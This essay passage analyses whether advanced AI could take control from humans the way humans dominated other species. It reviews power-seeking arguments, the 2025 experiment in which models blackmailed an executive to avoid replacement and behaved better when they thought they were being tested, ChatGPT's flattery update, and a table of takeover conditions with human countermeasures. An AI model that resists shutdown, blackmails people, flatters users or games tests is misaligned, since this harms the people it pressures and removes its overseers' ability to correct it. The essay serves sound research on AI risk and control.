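Pinker and John Tooby have made similar objections. Both defend the theory of the cognitive niche, but they can accept that intelligence gave humans control and still consistently deny that an intelligent machine would seek it.

The elephants are evidence about rank within a group, though, and the second-species argument is about control over other species. One species can destroy another without wanting to dominate it. People wiped out the mammoths because they wanted meat, and the farmers who clear orangutan forests for palm oil have nothing against orangutans.

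The usual reply to Zador and LeCun is that control is useful for almost any goal. Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it an instinct to survive.

To see why this might hold for many goals, suppose an agent can go through one of two doors. The first leads to a single outcome, and the second lets it choose among nine others. If the outcome the agent wants is equally likely to be any of the ten, it will prefer the second door 90% of the time. Being switched off is like the first door because it leaves only one future. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for simplified environments.

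The proof covers goals drawn at random, but developers try to choose goals deliberately. In a 2019 online debate with Russell, LeCun argued that people clever enough to build such a machine would not be foolish enough to give it so crude a goal without safeguards. An agent can also have goals that conflict with seizing control, such as doing only what its owner has approved. So the reply shows that a machine could seek power without an instinct to dominate, but not that machines will seek it.

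Experiments have since made it harder to say that AI systems lack anything like a survival drive. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic placed 16 leading models in a fictional company and gave them access to its emails. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. Some models did this even when they faced replacement but their goals did not conflict with the company's.

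The researchers wrote the story to leave the models almost no option but blackmail, and the models may have recognized a familiar plot. In one version, they asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real and 7% of the time when it concluded that it was a test. The experiment therefore can't show how often a model would blackmail someone in real use, but it is evidence against the idea that only evolution can produce such behaviour.

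Agüera y Arcas suggests that AI models can reproduce every kind of human behaviour, including jealousy and the wish to control, because they learn from human writing. He cites Sydney, an alter ego of Microsoft's chatbot that was possessive towards a user. Although AI did not go through natural selection, it learns from text written by people who did. If Hendrycks is right, competition between AI systems could strengthen such tendencies later. Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence alone does not produce a wish to dominate, but machines could acquire that wish, or behave as though they had it, in several other ways.

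### Power, technology and institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison with a species. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming independent agents. They argue that intelligence is too ill defined to compare between species, and that what matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment. In their view, human power comes largely from technology, and AI is another such technology.

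*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, replies that size is hard to compare too. It is unclear whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. Similarly, the paper argues, we can say that one mind is far more intelligent than another without being able to rank Mozart and Einstein. This is a good answer to the complaint about definitions, but it doesn't address the point about power, since a jumbo jet is much larger than its pilot and still goes where the pilot steers it.

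The two sides also disagree about how quickly AI will gain influence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to adopt it slowly wherever mistakes can cause serious harm. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate when its maker tested it but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A program called AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because letting them learn from crashes would have been too dangerous.

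The forecasters answer that the most aggressive users, not the most careful, will set the pace of adoption. While hospitals hesitated over official tools, 76% of doctors in one survey were using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most, and notes that in 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI developers.

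These figures show that people adopt AI quickly, but using a system is different from handing over control to it. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan can ignore the answer. Hendrycks expects companies to gradually stop checking their AI's work after months or years in which nothing needed correcting, and to give it vaguer instructions. A company whose AI has produced successful advertisements from detailed descriptions for a year may just tell it to create the next campaign. Each step is reasonable, and a competitor that keeps its reviewers has higher costs.

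Narayanan and Kapoor have since moved closer to their critics' view of how capable AI will become. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, although expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote in their first tests. They still think people and organizations will set the pace of change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will take years unless regulators find a faster way to run them.

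Kapoor and colleagues want to look for such faster ways. They also say that institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform, and they want society to prepare to withstand failures instead of relying only on machines working as intended. Such preparation seems sensible whichever side is right about intelligence. But institutions consist largely of people following rules, and the AI Futures Project expects a superintelligent system to influence officials until they remove the rules. So whether institutions can slow such a machine depends partly on how well it can persuade people.

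Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that political power comes from authority and trust, which get many people to work with a leader, and hardly at all from brilliant scheming. Physicists do not run the world, and he suggests that extreme power may be even less related to abstract reasoning than to height. Among Swedish chief executives, however, intelligence counted for more than height. His broader point still fits the evidence that the most intelligent people seldom lead.

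A machine that was only very good at science might therefore have little power. But Patel thinks intelligence matters much more for groups than for individuals, and he expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means. A commenter on his essay adds that thousands of nearly identical copies could cooperate more closely than any group of people. Humans could then lose control to machine-run organizations, even if no single machine outwitted a president.

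### Cooperation between unequal species

Agüera y Arcas thinks that the fear of machine dominance comes from our own history as status-seeking apes. In his view, dominance hierarchies let quarrelsome animals of one species avoid constant fights, so it makes little sense to ask which species is on top. He borrows an example from the anthropologist James C. Scott. Wheat spread across the world while the people who tended it became less healthy and less free, so although farmers seem to control wheat, one could equally say that wheat domesticated them.

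He also sees cooperation behind the major steps in evolution. Simpler cells joined together to form complex cells, which in turn joined to form animals. Noema's *AI Is Evolving* calls intelligence "fundamentally social" and attributes it to cooperation and division of labour among many agents. The Berkman Klein Center, which hosted a talk by Agüera y Arcas, reports that in his group's simulations, agents that model one another cooperate more than classical game theory predicts.

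He is right that rank does not extend across species, but one species can control another without outranking it. Farmers decide which wheat to sow and when to cut it, even if they depend on it too much to stop growing it. Wheat has become common without gaining any control over those decisions. Antikythera's chapter itself mentions battery chickens, which are hardly winners even though people keep them in extremely large numbers.

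A mutually beneficial relationship can also end when one side no longer needs the other. Bostrom gives the example of horses in the United States, whose numbers fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s, after tractors and cars replaced them. Economists can show that a weaker party always has something to trade, but they can't show that it will earn enough to live on. If a machine that costs five cents an hour to run does the same work as a person, nobody has a reason to pay the person more than five cents an hour.

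Agüera y Arcas argues that AI depends on people even more than people depend on one another, because people build and power it. This dependence is a safeguard for now, but he expects robots to take on an enormous range of physical work soon, which would weaken it.

Even a friendly partnership could reduce human control. When separate organisms join into a larger one, they typically lose the ability to reproduce alone. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but can no longer live outside a cell. Agüera y Arcas describes how people have become similarly dependent on electronics. Destroying all electronic equipment would not have been a catastrophe for the United States in 1924, when only half of households had electricity, but today it would quickly cause mass deaths. If people come to depend on AI in the same way, they may be unable to switch it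 off, even if it has never opposed them.

Cooperation among intelligent agents also does not protect outsiders. In the stag hunt, the two hunters do best by understanding and trusting each other, which lets them kill the stag. AI agents that model one another may cooperate well, but people benefit only if the agents are cooperating with them.

### People as prey

Machines would have the kind of advantage over people that hunters have over prey if they could predict what people would do and coordinate their own actions, like the hunters who guarded the exits of a thicket. People who lose confidence in an AI system can switch it off, cut its access to computers and money, or warn others. To prevent this, the system would have to predict which of these they would try, or have enough copies in the right places to block them all.

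The hunters could stand wherever they liked, but an AI system can block an exit only if it has access to it, and people decide how much access to give. People can also make themselves hard to predict. Knowing an animal's habit did not help when the animal chose at random, and knowing an inspector's habits does not help an AI system if the inspector checks its work at random times. Unlike kudu, people can agree on such measures in advance.

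People can also study an AI system before it has a chance to harm them, by testing it in invented situations, reading its messages and examining its internal workings. But a system that is good at modelling people may recognize a test and behave well until it is over. In the blackmail experiment, Claude behaved much better when it thought the situation was a test, which suggests that this problem matters.

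The comparison with hunting is too optimistic in one respect, because a country that fears its rival may give its own AI systems access that it would otherwise refuse, and prey have no reason to help hunters in this way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that competition between the United States and China could lead both to neglect safety, until humanity loses control of AI altogether. They add that AI systems able to copy themselves could become far more numerous than people.

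Machines might also lure people without understanding them, as *Portia* spiders lure their prey. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had caused ChatGPT to flatter users excessively. The company explained that it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people like agreement. Nobody had intended the flattery, and the model did not need a theory of mind to produce it. An AI system with hundreds of millions of users can learn by trial and error far faster than a spider.

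### Measurements of prediction, persuasion and teamwork

The largest test of how well AI predicts people comes from Marcel Binz and colleagues, who in 2025 trained a language model called Centaur on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted participants whose choices it had not seen better than psychologists' own models did in almost every experiment. But the participants were choosing among a few options set by an experimenter and had no reason to hide what they would do. A model can do well at this by behaviour-reading. The test did not measure whether Centaur could predict someone trying to outwit it.

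In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models to measure how persuasive the models were. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The most effective models filled their messages with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than one percentage point to the change in opinion.

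That last result is surprising if persuasion depends on modelling the other person's mind. A smaller experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, also from 2025, did find a benefit from tailoring. They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, a model from 2023. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than in debates between people. Without those facts, its advantage over human debaters was not statistically significant. Hackenburg's result deserves more weight because the study was much larger and covered many models, although GPT-4 may have used the personal facts more effectively in a debate than in an ordinary conversation.

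Both experiments measured opinions on a questionnaire after a short exchange. Shifting someone's answer by a few points is much easier than persuading a guard to hand over a password or an official to give up a power. In real politics, other people and other AI systems would also argue the opposite case.

Results on coordination among AI agents are mixed. Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) had language models play repeated games against each other. GPT-4 did well in the prisoner's dilemma, where it could protect itself by refusing to forgive a player who cheated. It did badly in a game where both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one, because it failed to take turns. It improved when the researchers told it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, which fits the theory that modelling a partner's mind helps with coordination.

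Anthropic reported in 2025 that a team of agents, with one directing the others, did 90% better than a single agent on the company's internal test of research tasks, but the team also used far more computing. On a related test of finding information online, the amount of text the agents processed explained 80% of the variation in success. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from doing more work, just as a larger group of people would find more even if they searched separately.

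In January 2026 Arpandeep Khatua and colleagues gave pairs of coding agents two features to add to the same program. The pairs succeeded about 30% less often than one agent that did both jobs. The agents in all these tests are older than the best systems of late 2026, so the failures may already be out of date. The researchers also assigned the tasks openly, and did not measure whether agents could conceal a shared plan or keep to it against their developers' wishes. The comparison with hunters requires that kind of coordination.

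### What the comparison requires

Each explanation of human success leads to a different version of the second-species argument. Every version requires that the machines pursue aims that conflict with people's, or at least act without regard for them. The table lists what else would have to be true for each version.

| Explanation of human success | What would have to be true of machines | What could prevent it |
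|---|---|---|
| Mind-modelling | They can predict people who are trying to mislead them, even in new situations | Random checks, and tests that machines cannot recognize |
| Coordination | Many systems can follow a shared plan that people have not approved | Limits on what systems can send one another, and monitoring of their messages |
| Culture | They build up knowledge faster than people can understand or use it | Slow experiments, and people who learn from the same discoveries |
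| Weapons | They control force, money or essential equipment that people cannot take back | Human control over access, with ways to run essential services without AI |
| Numbers | They can run many copies on hardware that people cannot switch off | Human control over chips, data centres and electricity |
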